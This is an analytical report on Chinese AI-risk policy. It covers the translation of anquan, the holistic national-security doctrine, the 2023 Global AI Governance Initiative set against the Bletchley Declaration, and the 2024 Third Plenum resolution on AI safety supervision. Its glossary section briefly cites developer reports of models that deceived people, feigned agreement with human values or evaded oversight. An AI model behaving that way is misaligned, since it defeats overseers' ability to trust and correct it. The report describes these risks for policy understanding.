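# How Chinese national-security thinking treats AI risk

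## Terms, institutions and the Chinese idea of national security

Since 2023, Chinese Communist Party leaders, Chinese regulators and researchers at state-linked institutes have treated artificial intelligence (AI) as a matter of national security. The dangers they see include subversive chatbot output, AI help with building weapons, AI systems that escape human control, and falling behind the United States. Some of these concerns resemble those of Western governments and AI companies, while others come from a political tradition in which security means, first of all, the survival of party rule. To tell them apart, a reader needs to know some key terms, who is speaking, and roughly how binding each document is.

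### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both "safety" and "security", so a translator has to pick one, and the choice affects how readers understand the rest of the text. Chinese drafters titled their 2025 national standard for generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like) "Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service" in English. Translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) wrote "Basic Safety Requirements" instead. They say in a note to CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) that the drafters deal mainly with accidents and unforeseen problems, which English speakers call safety, and less with deliberate abuse or sabotage.

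An English reader would not guess the contents from either word. Developers must guard against 31 listed risks, and as Alex Colville points out in the China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), violations of "core socialist values" head the list, among them undermining national unity. Companies must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions to check for such output, and refresh it every month. CSET's *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025) similarly says that the whole family of standards reflects the leadership's worry about output that the party finds objectionable, though the standards also cover algorithmic bias, personal data and copyright.

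Analysts disagree about how far the meaning has widened since. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, found that the party's stock phrase "safe/secure, reliable and controllable" used to refer mainly to national security and sovereign control over the technology. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, an October 2024 survey of Chinese bodies comparable to the British and American AI safety institutes, relies on his reading. Sheehan has also argued that *anquan* in policy documents now covers dangers that worry foreign researchers, including existential ones. Colville thinks Western readers have exaggerated this change. Seventeen Chinese companies signed a pledge on "AI safety and security" in December 2024, and because ten of them contributed to the content standards, he interprets the pledge in light of those standards. Colville's evidence is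 good on what companies must do in China but weaker on what scientists or party leaders privately fear, since a word can gain a new sense and keep the old one.

The practical way to tell whether a passage means safety or security is to look at which hazard it names. Some translators print both words, as ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* does when it translates the Chinese term as "safety/security". Official English is also inconsistent. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0*, from China's cybersecurity standards committee, has "safety" in its title and "security" in its first principle.

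### The holistic view of national security

Xi Jinping set out the doctrine behind this usage on 15 April 2014, at the first meeting of the party's new National Security Commission. In the speech, published in English as *A Holistic View of National Security* (2021), he made the people's security the ultimate goal, political security the "fundamental task" and economic security the foundation. He named eleven fields of security, which did not include AI: political, homeland, military, economic, cultural, social, science and technology, information, ecological, resource and nuclear.

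The doctrine has several English names, including the Comprehensive National Security Concept and the Overall National Security Outlook. The Center for Strategic Translation's glossary entry *Total National Security Paradigm* traces its roots to Mao's warnings about "peaceful evolution", meaning Western efforts to bring down communist states from within, and to the lesson the party drew from the Soviet collapse. On this account, Xi changed the scale of the idea more than its substance, turning earlier leaders' warnings about dissent, protest and online media into a system.

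The list of fields was open from the start, since Xi spoke of a system that integrates "such elements as" the eleven. By 2024 it had grown to twenty. Yu Tiejun (于铁军, 2024), a professor of international relations at Peking University, lists the nine additions in *比较视野下的国家安全体系和能力建设* ("Building national security systems and capacity in comparative perspective"). They are overseas interests, space, the deep sea, the polar regions, biology, finance, food, AI and data. Yu doesn't say when AI was added or describe a procedure for adding a field.

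A place on the list changes how the state organises itself more directly than it changes what a company must do. Yu writes that the departments concerned with each field have tightened their coordination. The Center for Strategic Translation writes that leaders in Leninist systems need a theoretical framework before they can overhaul the bureaucracy. Under China's national-security framework, the state security apparatus has expanded into lower levels of government. Counter-espionage agencies now speak publicly about consumer software. In March 2026, during a craze for the AI agent OpenClaw (an agent carries out tasks on a user's behalf), the Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" warning that the software could spread misinformation. The manual's title drew more than a million views on one social platform, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*.

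However, being one of twenty items on a list is poor evidence of priority. Yu himself complains that the doctrine's breadth makes it harder to coordinate the work and to separate urgent matters from lesser ones. Foreign critics go further. *Ideological Security as National Security*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, says the doctrine has grown to cover nearly all policymaking. If that is right, an official in Beijing who calls AI a national-security matter is committing to less than an official in Washington who uses the same words.

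Xi's 2014 formula gives development and security equal attention and makes each a condition of the other. One essay in the China Leadership Monitor, a journal on Chinese politics, argues that security now comes first, and quotes Xi in 2016 calling it the top priority. AI fits that reading badly, since Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, judge that the leadership's immediate priority has been AI innovation for economic growth, even as leaders have signalled concern about safety. In January 2025 Ding Xuexiang, a member of the party's top body, the Politburo Standing Committee, denied that the two conflict and compared safety to the brakes that let a driver accelerate with confidence, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*.

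### Who speaks, and with what authority

The Central Committee adopts the party's main resolutions. The smaller Politburo, and the Standing Committee within it, lead the party between the Central Committee's meetings. A speech by a Politburo member signals policy direction even when it creates no rule. The State Council, China's cabinet, ranks below these party bodies and oversees the ministries. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* notes that the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planner, used its 2026 work report to call for AI legislation and for faster work on a framework to prevent and control AI risks.

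The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the most important body for companies. It is the country's main online censor and also regulates AI, reviewing generative AI products before they reach the public. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* concludes that if China ever blocked a model on safety grounds, the CAC would probably make the decision. TC260, a committee in the national standards system, writes the technical details under the CAC's guidance. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls TC260 China's most influential AI standards body.

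The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. It uses a platform named Fangsheng to test models for violent content, gender bias and "appeals for rights" in their output. The last category may reflect concern about machines that resist control. CAICT also leads an industry alliance, which gives its views some reach among developers. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, CAICT researchers accepted in a November 2025 report that loss of control could happen, but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because they thought it unlikely to happen soon.

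Another think tank, CICIR (short for the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations), has closer ties to the security services through its affiliation with the Ministry of State Security. *Chinese Think Tank Profiled by DNI Open Source Center* (Aftergood, 2011) quotes a US government profile, according to which Chinese media "rarely acknowledged" the affiliation. CICIR houses a flagship research centre on the holistic view, according to a China Leadership Monitor account of the ministry's rise under Xi. Its analysts therefore write within that doctrine, but a signed article presents the author's own argument, not the ministry's position.

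Military scholars also take part in this discussion. A professor at the People's Liberation Army's National Defence University contributed to a set of articles in CICIR's journal on the American operation in Venezuela, according to CSIS's introduction to Yang's essay from the same set. In 2015, just after the National Security Law was passed, the armed forces founded their own national-security think tank, as Chen reported at the time in *China's military sets up first national security think tank*.

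University centres have looser ties to power and more contact with foreigners. Tsinghua University in Beijing has an Institute for AI International Governance, led by the policy scholar Xue Lan, and a Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), which says in its *External Security Risks for China 2026* (2026) that it offers policy suggestions to decision-makers. Singer and colleagues describe academics as main conduits for policy ideas in the Chinese system. They also found that the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network that has presented itself since February 2025 as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, lists Tsinghua's address and telephone number. The association's leaders claim government support, which Singer and colleagues find credible, though they could not establish the exact relationship. Such uncertainty is common. A "state-linked analyst"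 works at a body that the party-state owns, supervises or staffs, and may inform policy without stating official policy.

### How much a document binds

Documents, like institutions, carry different degrees of authority. The order below runs from strongest to weakest and is as much political as legal, because the party directs the state that makes the law.

| Kind of document | Issued by | Example | Force |
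|---|---|---|---|
| Party resolution | Central Committee | Third Plenum resolution, 2024 | Commits party and state bodies; reaches companies only through later laws and rules |
| Law | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | National Security Law, 2015 | Binding nationwide |
| Departmental rule | CAC and other ministries | Interim Measures on generative AI, 2023 | Binding on the services it covers |
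| National standard | State standards authorities, through TC260 | GB/T 45654-2025 on generative AI | Formally recommended; in practice a yardstick for approval |
| Guidance framework | TC260 | AI Safety Governance Framework | Voluntary |
| Journal essay | Individual analysts | Articles in CICIR's journal | None |

The measures and the standard in the middle rows work together. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other bodies issued the *Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which are binding but rather abstract. For instance, providers must take "effective measures" to make output more accurate. ChinaTalk's *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* identifies registration as the most important means of enforcing the measures, and a company that registers has to document how it complies. The standard supplies the detail.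 The "T" in its number marks it as recommended, yet Colville reports that a model must pass the CAC's standards before it can launch legally. CSET's translators question how strictly the more demanding provisions will be enforced while Chinese companies compete so hard and release models so fast.

Risks named in one document can be left out of a more authoritative one. In February 2024, TC260 published technical guidance on testing generative AI that encouraged companies to consider "long-term risks" such as deception and self-improvement, but prescribed no tests for them. The committee's draft national standard on the same subject, circulated that May, omitted the passage. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* highlights the omission because a national standard carries more authority. So a risk that appears in a framework or an essay is one that Chinese experts take seriously, but regulators may still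 be far from enforcing any requirement on it.

### Technical terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the agents built on them. The Chinese term *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能) can mean either general-purpose AI or artificial general intelligence, and the second usually implies a far more advanced system.

CBRN misuse is the use of AI to help make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One way evaluators test for it is to check whether a model will advise a user on producing dangerous chemicals. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Singer and colleagues call the evidence for such catastrophic risks inconclusive but growing, and cite developers' own reports of models that deceived, feigned agreement with human values or evaded oversight.

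Interpretability is research that explains a model's behaviour from its internal workings. Regulators more often ask for "explainability", a broader requirement that someone can account for an output, with or without looking inside the model. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, modify and run, and its developer cannot recall it after release. DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese reasoning model that shook financial markets in January 2025, is an open-weight model.

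### What outsiders can see

Debate inside the party and the security services is not public. CICIR writes internal reports as well as journal articles, and one internal report became known abroad only because it reached the press. According to Lee (2020), it warned the leadership of a wave of hostility after the coronavirus outbreak. Some Chinese scholars want more openness. Yu calls for the "demystification" of national-security governance and notes that the United States, Russia and Japan publish their security strategies. For China, he can cite only the Politburo's approval of an outline in 2015 and of a strategy for 2021–2025. Even technical texts can be slow to appear. Chinese authorities finalised two standards on AI training data and data labelling in April 2025, but CSET had found no public full text of either by that December.

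Few people translate this material into English. CSET translates standards and regulations, and CSIS translates texts by officials and think-tank heads on the holistic view. Translation takes time. For example, CSET's English version of the generative AI standard dates from May 2026, more than a year after the Chinese authorities issued the original.

Much of the ongoing news comes from Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation that also promotes international cooperation on AI safety and is involved in what it covers. Concordia has collected examples of good safety practice jointly with CAICT, and it hosted a forum at the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai, the subject of its own *Special Edition*. In Carnegie Council's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), two of its staff, Kwan Yee Ng and Brian Tse, discussed how to build momentum towards global norms. Ng also contributed to the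 *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Concordia therefore has an interest in showing that Chinese concern is real. Its briefs also report unwelcome findings, such as CAICT's low ranking of loss of control, which makes them more credible.

The English-language accounts rely on one another. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* searched Chinese sources directly but took its English-language leads from Concordia, Sheehan and one academic book. Colville notes that two scientists who had input into the content standards had written a paper on international AI safety with Sheehan and Scott Singer. When several of these accounts agree, they may be repeating the same reading of a single Chinese text.

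## The Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023

The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping announced on 18 October 2023, is China's general statement of how the world should govern AI. It creates no legal duties in China or abroad, so its importance depends on how Chinese diplomats and regulators have used its wording since.

### The setting

Xi spoke in Beijing at the third Belt and Road Forum, a meeting of countries that take part in China's overseas infrastructure and investment programme. His speech, *Building an Open, Inclusive and Interconnected World For Common Development* (2023), has two sentences on AI. They are in the fifth of eight steps for the programme, next to a pledge to raise the number of joint research laboratories to 100 within five years. Elsewhere, Xi opposed "unilateral sanctions, economic coercion and decoupling and supply chain disruption", without naming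 a country.

The day before, the US Commerce Department had tightened its controls on chips for advanced AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) presents the new rules as closing gaps in the controls of October 2022. Officials added a limit on performance density to stop chipmakers from designing around the older threshold. They also required a licence for sales anywhere in the world to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. They argued that advanced AI makes military planning faster and more accurate. The timing was probably a coincidence, since governments rarely approve an eleven-point text overnight, but Chinese officials had had a year to work out their objection to the original controls.

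China's UN ambassador sent the Initiative to the Secretary-General in a *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023). The letter's heading lists the Biological Weapons Convention among several agenda items, although the Initiative does not name any type of weapon. China already had a published position when its delegates attended Britain's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November.

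### The eleven proposals

The English version of the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has three opening paragraphs and eleven proposals. The opening repeats Xi's pairing of development with security and calls for AI that is "more secure, reliable, controllable, and equitable", which adds "equitable" to the party's stock phrase. The table sorts the proposals by whether they mainly address a hazard of the technology, a rival's conduct or a claim to development.

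| Proposal | Mainly addresses |
|---|---|
| People-centred AI, used for sustainable development, climate and biodiversity | Development |
| Respect for other countries' sovereignty and laws; no manipulation of opinion or interference | A rival's conduct |
| Joint action against misuse by terrorists, extremists and criminals; prudence in military AI | Hazard, though the military sentence is aimed at "major countries" |
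| Equal rights to develop and use AI; open source; no exclusive groups, monopolies or coercive measures | Development and a rival's conduct |
| Testing by risk level, tiered management, explainability, predictability, human control | Hazard |
| Privacy and data security | Hazard |
| Fairness and non-discrimination | Hazard |
| Ethical rules, review and accountability | Hazard |
| Wide participation, consensus and respect for national differences | Procedure |
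| AI tools for preventing AI risks | Hazard |
| A stronger voice and more aid for developing countries; talks on an institution under the United Nations | Development |

Six of the Initiative's eleven points mainly concern hazards, but its strongest language is directed at other governments. It declares opposition four times, once to the theft and leaking of personal data and three times to things that states do to one another.

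Under the sovereignty proposal, suppliers should obey the laws of the countries they sell to, which would bind Chinese exporters as much as American ones. The proposal also condemns using AI to spread disinformation or to intervene in other countries' "social systems and social order". The Chinese text in the Cyberspace Administration's bilingual release is stronger than the English. Suppliers must also accept the other country's legal jurisdiction, and the text objects to exploiting an *advantage* in AI technology, which points at whoever is ahead. China's domestic rules ban chatbot output that incites subversion or harms the nation's image. The Initiative doesn't list banned content, and doesn't need to, because a state with a protected "social order" can decide for itself what to censor.

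The Global AI Governance Initiative proposes equal rights for all countries, "regardless of their size, strength, or social system". It opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development, and "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt supply chains. It names nobody, but American chip controls fit the description. The Chinese text calls both the obstruction and the disruption malicious, but the English version omits the word. The same proposal asks developers to release AI on open-source terms, which helps countries that cannot build their own. Open release is also irreversible, which makes misuse by terrorists harder to prevent. The Initiative asks for such misuse to be prevented in a neighbouring paragraph, but doesn't discuss the conflict between the two requests.

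The Global AI Governance Initiative names terrorists, "extreme forces" and transnational criminal groups as actors that might misuse AI, but it does not describe what they might do, such as make a pathogen or attack a power grid. It asks for a "prudent and responsible attitude" toward military AI and proposes no limits.

The Initiative mentions human control once, in a sentence on what "R&D entities" should do: make AI more explainable and predictable, improve their data, "ensure that AI always remains under human control" and build systems that others can review, monitor and trace. It doesn't define control or specify who would test a system and what should happen if it fails. On launch day the ministry listed the Initiative's "core components" in its *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). The list includes risk-based testing, opposition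 to exclusive groups, aid to developing countries and the UN institution. It omits terrorist misuse and refers to human control only with the word "controllable". A press summary is weak evidence of priorities, but it does show what the ministry wanted reporters to cover.

The wording on a UN institution is cautious. China supports "discussions" about establishing one but says nothing about its powers. In another proposal, it calls for consensus, gradual steps and "full respect" for national differences. A government could endorse all of this and still reject any particular institution.

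Chinese analysts don't always divide the proposals this way. In 2024 an official social-science website published commentaries on the Initiative, later collected with English translations as *为全球人工智能治理提供中国方案* (2024) ("Providing a Chinese solution for global AI governance"). Lang Ping, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, writes that the Initiative's main purpose is to prevent risk, and invokes the holistic view of national security. But Lang also treats risk as partly subjective, since a country with strong security capabilities may not feel threatened by something that alarms a weaker one. Li Yan, of the security-linked think tank CICIR, sees falling behind as one of the dangers. Li's examples of the risks that the Initiative raises are the "intelligence gap", uneven development and a new divide between North and South.

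### Comparison with the Bletchley Declaration

The European Union and twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, signed the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The declaration overlaps with the Initiative on privacy, bias, explainability and help for developing countries, and also allows each country to classify risks according to its national circumstances.

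The two texts differ most in the hazards they describe. The Bletchley Declaration singles out frontier AI and warns of deliberate misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". It is especially concerned with cybersecurity and biotechnology, and acknowledges that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The Initiative does not treat frontier models as a separate category or mention catastrophe, but it does cover military AI, which the Declaration omits. Both texts address disinformation. The Declaration warns that frontier models may amplify it, while the Initiative treats it as an offence by one state against another.

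The duties on developers differ accordingly. The Declaration gives those who build unusually powerful systems a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, through testing and evaluation, and encourages them to disclose how they plan to measure and reduce harmful capabilities. The Initiative sets the same expectations for all developers, whatever they build, and includes no call for advance disclosure. The Initiative's demand for human control is more absolute, but the Declaration would be easier for a regulator to turn into a checklist.

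The Initiative focuses much more than the Bletchley Declaration on what governments owe one another. The Bletchley signatories agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, develop risk-based national policies and support an international research network, working through existing forums. The Declaration does not call for a new UN institution or use the words "sovereignty" or "monopoly".

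China's signature shows that its government could accept the language of catastrophic harm and loss of control in an international text. However, a negotiated declaration is weaker evidence of what Chinese officials think than a text they drafted alone. On the summit's second day, ten governments, the European Union and a group of AI companies backed a separate statement on testing models, the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023), but neither China nor any Chinese company is listed among them.

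### Later use in diplomacy

China first used the Initiative as the basis for a UN resolution in 2024. That March, the General Assembly had adopted its first resolution on AI, which the United States drafted and China co-sponsored. On 1 July it adopted a Chinese draft, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), without a vote. More than 140 countries sponsored the Chinese resolution, including the United States. Li Linxu wrote in *UN Adopts China's Resolution on AI Cooperation* (2024), an article for China's official *Science and Technology Daily*, that the resolution embodies the Initiative's core principles.

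The resolution retains the Initiative's developmental claims. It calls for richer countries to provide training, joint laboratories and technology transfer "on mutually agreed terms", and for the Secretary-General to report on the difficulties that developing countries face. But it never mentions the Initiative, and it changes or drops much of the Initiative's wording. It replaces equal *rights* to develop AI with equal *opportunities*, and adds respect for intellectual property. It reduces the attack on coercive measures to concern about "actions inconsistent with international law", and replaces "secure, reliable, controllable" with "safe, secure and trustworthy", the formula in the title of the American resolution. It repeatedly mentions human rights, a term that the Initiative's English text does not use. It contains no line on human control and excludes military uses.

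The resolution is not binding, and Bloomberg (2024) called it largely symbolic, but China's ambassador, Fu Cong, immediately used it to criticise a proposed US rule on investment in Chinese AI and chips. He cited its call for a "non-discriminatory business environment", Lederer (2024) reported for the Associated Press in *China and U.S. agree on something as Washington supports Beijing-sponsored UN resolution*. That phrase restated the complaint about coercive measures in milder words, in a resolution that the United States had co-sponsored.

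On 26 July 2025, days after the White House released its own AI plan, the World AI Conference in Shanghai published the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025). *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025), from the American standards institute ANSI, describes the plan as building on the Initiative, though the plan doesn't name it. The plan's thirteen points are more practical than the Initiative, with proposals on computing infrastructure, data, energy and water standards, and AI in public services. The plan omits the Initiative's sentences against exclusive groups and coercive measures, and proposes only to "reduce and remove technology barriers". It also omits the references to terrorists and military AI, and the phrase about human control.

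The plan's safety section nevertheless goes further than the Initiative in some respects. It keeps testing and tiered management, and adds sharing of threat information, emergency response, secure development standards and tracing systems to prevent misuse. The Foreign Ministry's English wording of the goals for AI also changed, from "secure, reliable, controllable, and equitable" in the Initiative to "safety, reliability, controllability, and fairness" in the plan. The four Chinese terms appear to be the same, with *anquan* now translated as "safety".

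China later replaced the 2023 sentence on a UN institution with support for two specific mechanisms, a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) records that the Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, the same month that a separate agreement founded the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai.

### How much the Initiative shaped

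Much of the Initiative was already Chinese law when Xi announced it. The interim measures on generative AI, which AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) reproduces in translation, had been in force since 15 August. They required equal emphasis on development and security, management by category and grade, steps against discrimination, and better training data. Some of the Initiative's other proposals had already appeared in Chinese diplomacy. In February 2023, *The Global Security Initiative Concept Paper*, written for another of Xi's programmes, had called for international AI security mechanisms with broad participation, according to AGORA's summary. The Chinese text of the AI Initiative also presents its appeal for joint risk prevention as an existing position, introducing it with "we reaffirm" where the English version has "we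 call on".

China had already called for human control of AI in July 2023, when its UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse" and that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". The quotations come from *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. The Initiative's line on human control did go beyond the interim measures, which do not mention it and which exempt developers who offer no service to the public. The Initiative addresses "R&D entities" directly, which matters because a dangerous model could exist in a laboratory long before anyone releases it.

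The simplest reading is that the Initiative is diplomacy aimed at the Global South. Xi launched it before Belt and Road countries and offered them equal rights and a larger voice. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting, notes that the emphasis on developing countries could bring China economic benefits and strengthen its leadership among them. The offer responds to a real grievance. Han Yonghui and two colleagues (2025), writing in a Chinese policy journal, cite a UN count of seven major AI governance initiatives outside the United Nations. Seven rich countries took part in all of them, while 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, took part in none.

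The Initiative carried Xi's name and gave domestic bodies terms that they then had to make concrete. At a TC260 meeting in the same week as the Bletchley summit, Gao Lin, who headed a bureau at the Cyberspace Administration, proposed using the Initiative as a guiding framework for developing standards. Li Yan similarly wanted government departments to follow up with management rules, standards and technical assessments, especially on content. TC260 later presented its AI Safety Governance Framework as carrying out the Initiative. Han and colleagues found that most Chinese research on global AI governance also centers on the Initiative, usually at a high level of abstraction.

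These citations show that officials invoked the Initiative, but not that it changed their decisions. Three of Gao's four suggestions, as SESEC lists them, were about publicising it through international exchanges, events and other platforms. Regulators who had just written the interim measures would probably have drafted standards anyway. There is a better case that the Initiative influenced policy on human control, where domestic rules had left a gap. The phrase reappeared in July 2026, when Xi told the World AI Conference that AI must always be "under human control". This time, in the passage that MIRI quotes, he also asked for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems to keep it there.

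## The Third Plenum resolution of 2024 and what followed from it

The party's Central Committee included AI safety in its programme for domestic reform at its Third Plenum, held from 15 to 18 July 2024, nine months after Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative. Third Plenums take place roughly every five years and have traditionally dealt with the economy. The 2024 resolution contains some 300 measures, due by 2029. One of them, twelve Chinese characters long, is to establish a system for supervising AI safety, and foreign analysts have inferred a great deal from it.

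### Four mentions of AI

AI is a minor subject in the resolution. In *Tech Policy at the Third Plenum*, Bit Wise found four mentions of AI in the fifty-page text and concluded that it was "not a central focus".

| Where the passage stands | Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|
| Section on new productive forces | 完善推动……人工智能……等战略性产业发展政策和治理体系 | AI is one of eight "strategic industries" that need better policy and governance systems |
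| Belt and Road cooperation | 加强……人工智能……等领域的多边合作平台建设 | AI is one of several fields for "multilateral platforms for cooperation" |
| Item 40, on cyberspace | 完善生成式人工智能发展和管理机制 | "improve the mechanisms for developing and managing generative artificial intelligence" |
| Item 51, on public security | 建立人工智能安全监管制度 | "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence" |

In the last two rows, the resolution uses 完善 (to improve something that exists) for generative AI and 建立 (to establish something new) for AI safety. The interim measures on generative AI had by then been in force for almost a year. The drafters evidently saw the supervision of AI safety as a new task, separate from the content rules that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) was already enforcing.

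The official English is milder than the Chinese. *Jianguan* (监管) combines supervision with regulation, so Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, suggests "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system" as a more direct translation. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, a review of 2024, notes that the official translators chose "safety" here, whereas translations of some earlier documents used "security". Other translators have not used "safety" consistently. CSIS's translation of a party study guide renders the same twelve characters with "AI safety" in the heading and "AI security" in the answer below it.

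Item 40 is in the resolution's part on culture. In the official English text, it appears alongside the integrated management of media and online opinion and the protection of minors on the internet. Item 51 is in Part XIII, on modernising the national security system. It places AI under "public security governance", rather than with the core machinery of national security in item 50 or foreign sanctions and interference in item 53. The Chinese term for "public security" here, *gonggong anquan* (公共安全), refers to dangers to the population at large and is different from the word used for the police. Item 51 begins with disaster relief and emergency response, then covers workplace accidents, food and drugs, and biosafety and biosecurity. Its last sentence covers both cybersecurity and AI.

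Where the resolution places AI matters because the text is so abstract that officials have little else to go on. The heading suggests which departments should act and with what tools. Under item 40, the tools would be content filters and the licensing of public services. The hazards in item 51 require monitoring, inspection and emergency plans.

Sheehan infers that the party had in mind threats to public safety on the scale of industrial disasters or epidemics. He says "with confidence" that the clause is not about what chatbots write, since the resolution deals with that elsewhere. That exclusion is well supported, but his inference about large-scale threats is less so. Food and drug safety is mostly routine product regulation, with licences, inspections and recalls. Regulators who supervised AI the same way might spend their time on faulty medical software and never examine whether a frontier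 model could help someone make a pathogen.

In an article for the China Media Project that September, Alex Colville instead connected the two passages, presenting the supervision system as serving the resolution's goal of better management of generative AI. The resolution lists the two in separate items, which counts against his reading of the text. His reading is more persuasive as a forecast of who would do the supervising, because the resolution mentions AI in the same sentence as cybersecurity, which the CAC handles.

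The resolution also separates AI safety from the contest with the United States, which the Initiative had not done. The AI safety clause appears among provisions on floods and contaminated food, with no mention of American chip controls. Party leaders cared at least as much about dependence on foreign technology and about sanctions, but the resolution covers these elsewhere, the first in passages on supply chains that name integrated circuits and the second in item 53.

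### What the party told its members

After a plenum, the party publishes guides that explain the resolution to its members. CSIS has translated part of one, *100 Questions for Study and Guidance on the Resolution*, for its Interpret: China project. Two party publishing houses compiled the guide, one under the Propaganda Department and the other under the Organization Department, which manages personnel. Question 97 is why China must establish a regulatory system for AI safety.

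The answer gives three reasons. First, AI is advancing quickly and may disrupt employment, law and ethics, privacy and "the norms of international relations", which could affect economic security and social stability. Second, high-quality growth requires governing AI while developing it, because "development first, governance later" has gone badly in the past. Third, China needs such a system to take part in and lead the global governance of AI.

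The second reason is the most strongly worded. The compilers warn of "unpredictable security risks" in a disruptive technology and want China to give up growth that comes "at the expense of safety". They ask regulators to look for loopholes and blind spots in each disruptive innovation and deal with them promptly. Taken literally, this would mean assessing new systems as they appear, without waiting for them to cause harm.

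The guide never mentions weapons, however, and the nearest it comes to loss of control is the stock phrase "safe, reliable, and controllable". It also doesn't say which body would regulate, which systems it would examine or what would happen to a developer that failed. This may be partly because the question it is answering is why China needs the system, not how the system should work. The guide is also inconsistent about AI's place in the doctrine. Under question 97 it calls AI security an important part of the holistic view of national security, but the sixteen fields of national security it lists under question 95 don't include AI, although that list is open-ended.

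The guide is unusually positive about Western regulation. It cites American AI standards, the European Union's rules and Britain's safety summit as evidence that all countries take AI safety seriously. But it opposes "walled gardens" in AI, which is CSIS's translation of 小院高墙 ("small yard, high fence"), Washington's phrase for narrow but strict technology controls. The guide thus uses foreign concern about safety to justify regulation at home while rejecting the restrictions that some of the same governments have imposed on China.

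The guide's authority is somewhat unclear. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI said in October 2024 that Xi and other members of the Politburo Standing Committee had co-edited the official study materials, and she described a passage on AI that closely matches question 97. But CSIS credits only the teams at the two publishers. Ng may have had a companion volume in mind, and party publishers would in any case not print a reading of the resolution that the leadership disliked. Still, it would be a mistake to quote the answer as Xi's own view.

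Other official comment varied in its priorities. Sheehan cites an article in the *People's Daily*, the newspaper of the Central Committee, that was much closer to Western discussions of frontier AI. It called for research into "frontier safety technology" and ways to keep general-purpose large models safe and controllable. On 12 August 2024 the CAC's director, Zhuang Rongwen, discussed the plenum in an interview with the state news agency Xinhua, which Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* summarises. He listed strengthening China's own large models and computing power first and guiding the use of AI across industries second, ahead of maintaining "safety/security bottom lines" through standards.

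The resolution says so little about the new system that writers could claim its authority for different conclusions. Zhang and Li (2025), economists at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences' Institute of Industrial Economics, argue in *Establishing an Artificial Intelligence Security Regulator System in China* that the system would remove institutional constraints and release new sources of growth. They want the government to lead, with markets and professional communities also playing a part. Analysts at CICIR, a security-linked think tank, predicted that AI safety would be a "key area of work" for five years.

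### The steps of 2025 and 2026

The party and state addressed AI safety at least six more times over the following eighteen months, but only the last of these steps made law.

| Step | What it says on AI | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Revised National Emergency Response Plan, 25 February 2025 | AI safety is among the risks to monitor | Directs government bodies; creates no duties for AI developers |
| Politburo session on a safer China, 28 February 2025 | AI safety belongs to public security, where prevention should come first | Signals policy |
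| Politburo session on AI, 25 April 2025 | "technology monitoring, risk early warning, and emergency response" (技术监测、风险预警、应急响应) | Signals policy |
| White paper on national security, May 2025 | A section on "emerging fields"; no heading names AI | States policy |
| Party recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan, October 2025 | "Strengthen AI governance" (加强人工智能治理) | Commits party and state planners |
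| Cybersecurity Law, Article 20, in force 1 January 2026 | Strengthen risk monitoring, assessment and safety supervision (加强风险监测评估和安全监管) | Law, but addressed to the state |

The February session has the clearest link to the resolution. According to Concordia AI, the Politburo grouped AI safety with disaster prevention, workplace safety, food and drug safety, and cybersecurity. Item 51 of the resolution lists the same areas in the same order and adds only biosafety. Whoever drafted the session's official summary almost certainly worked from that list. Xi also called for preventive measures.

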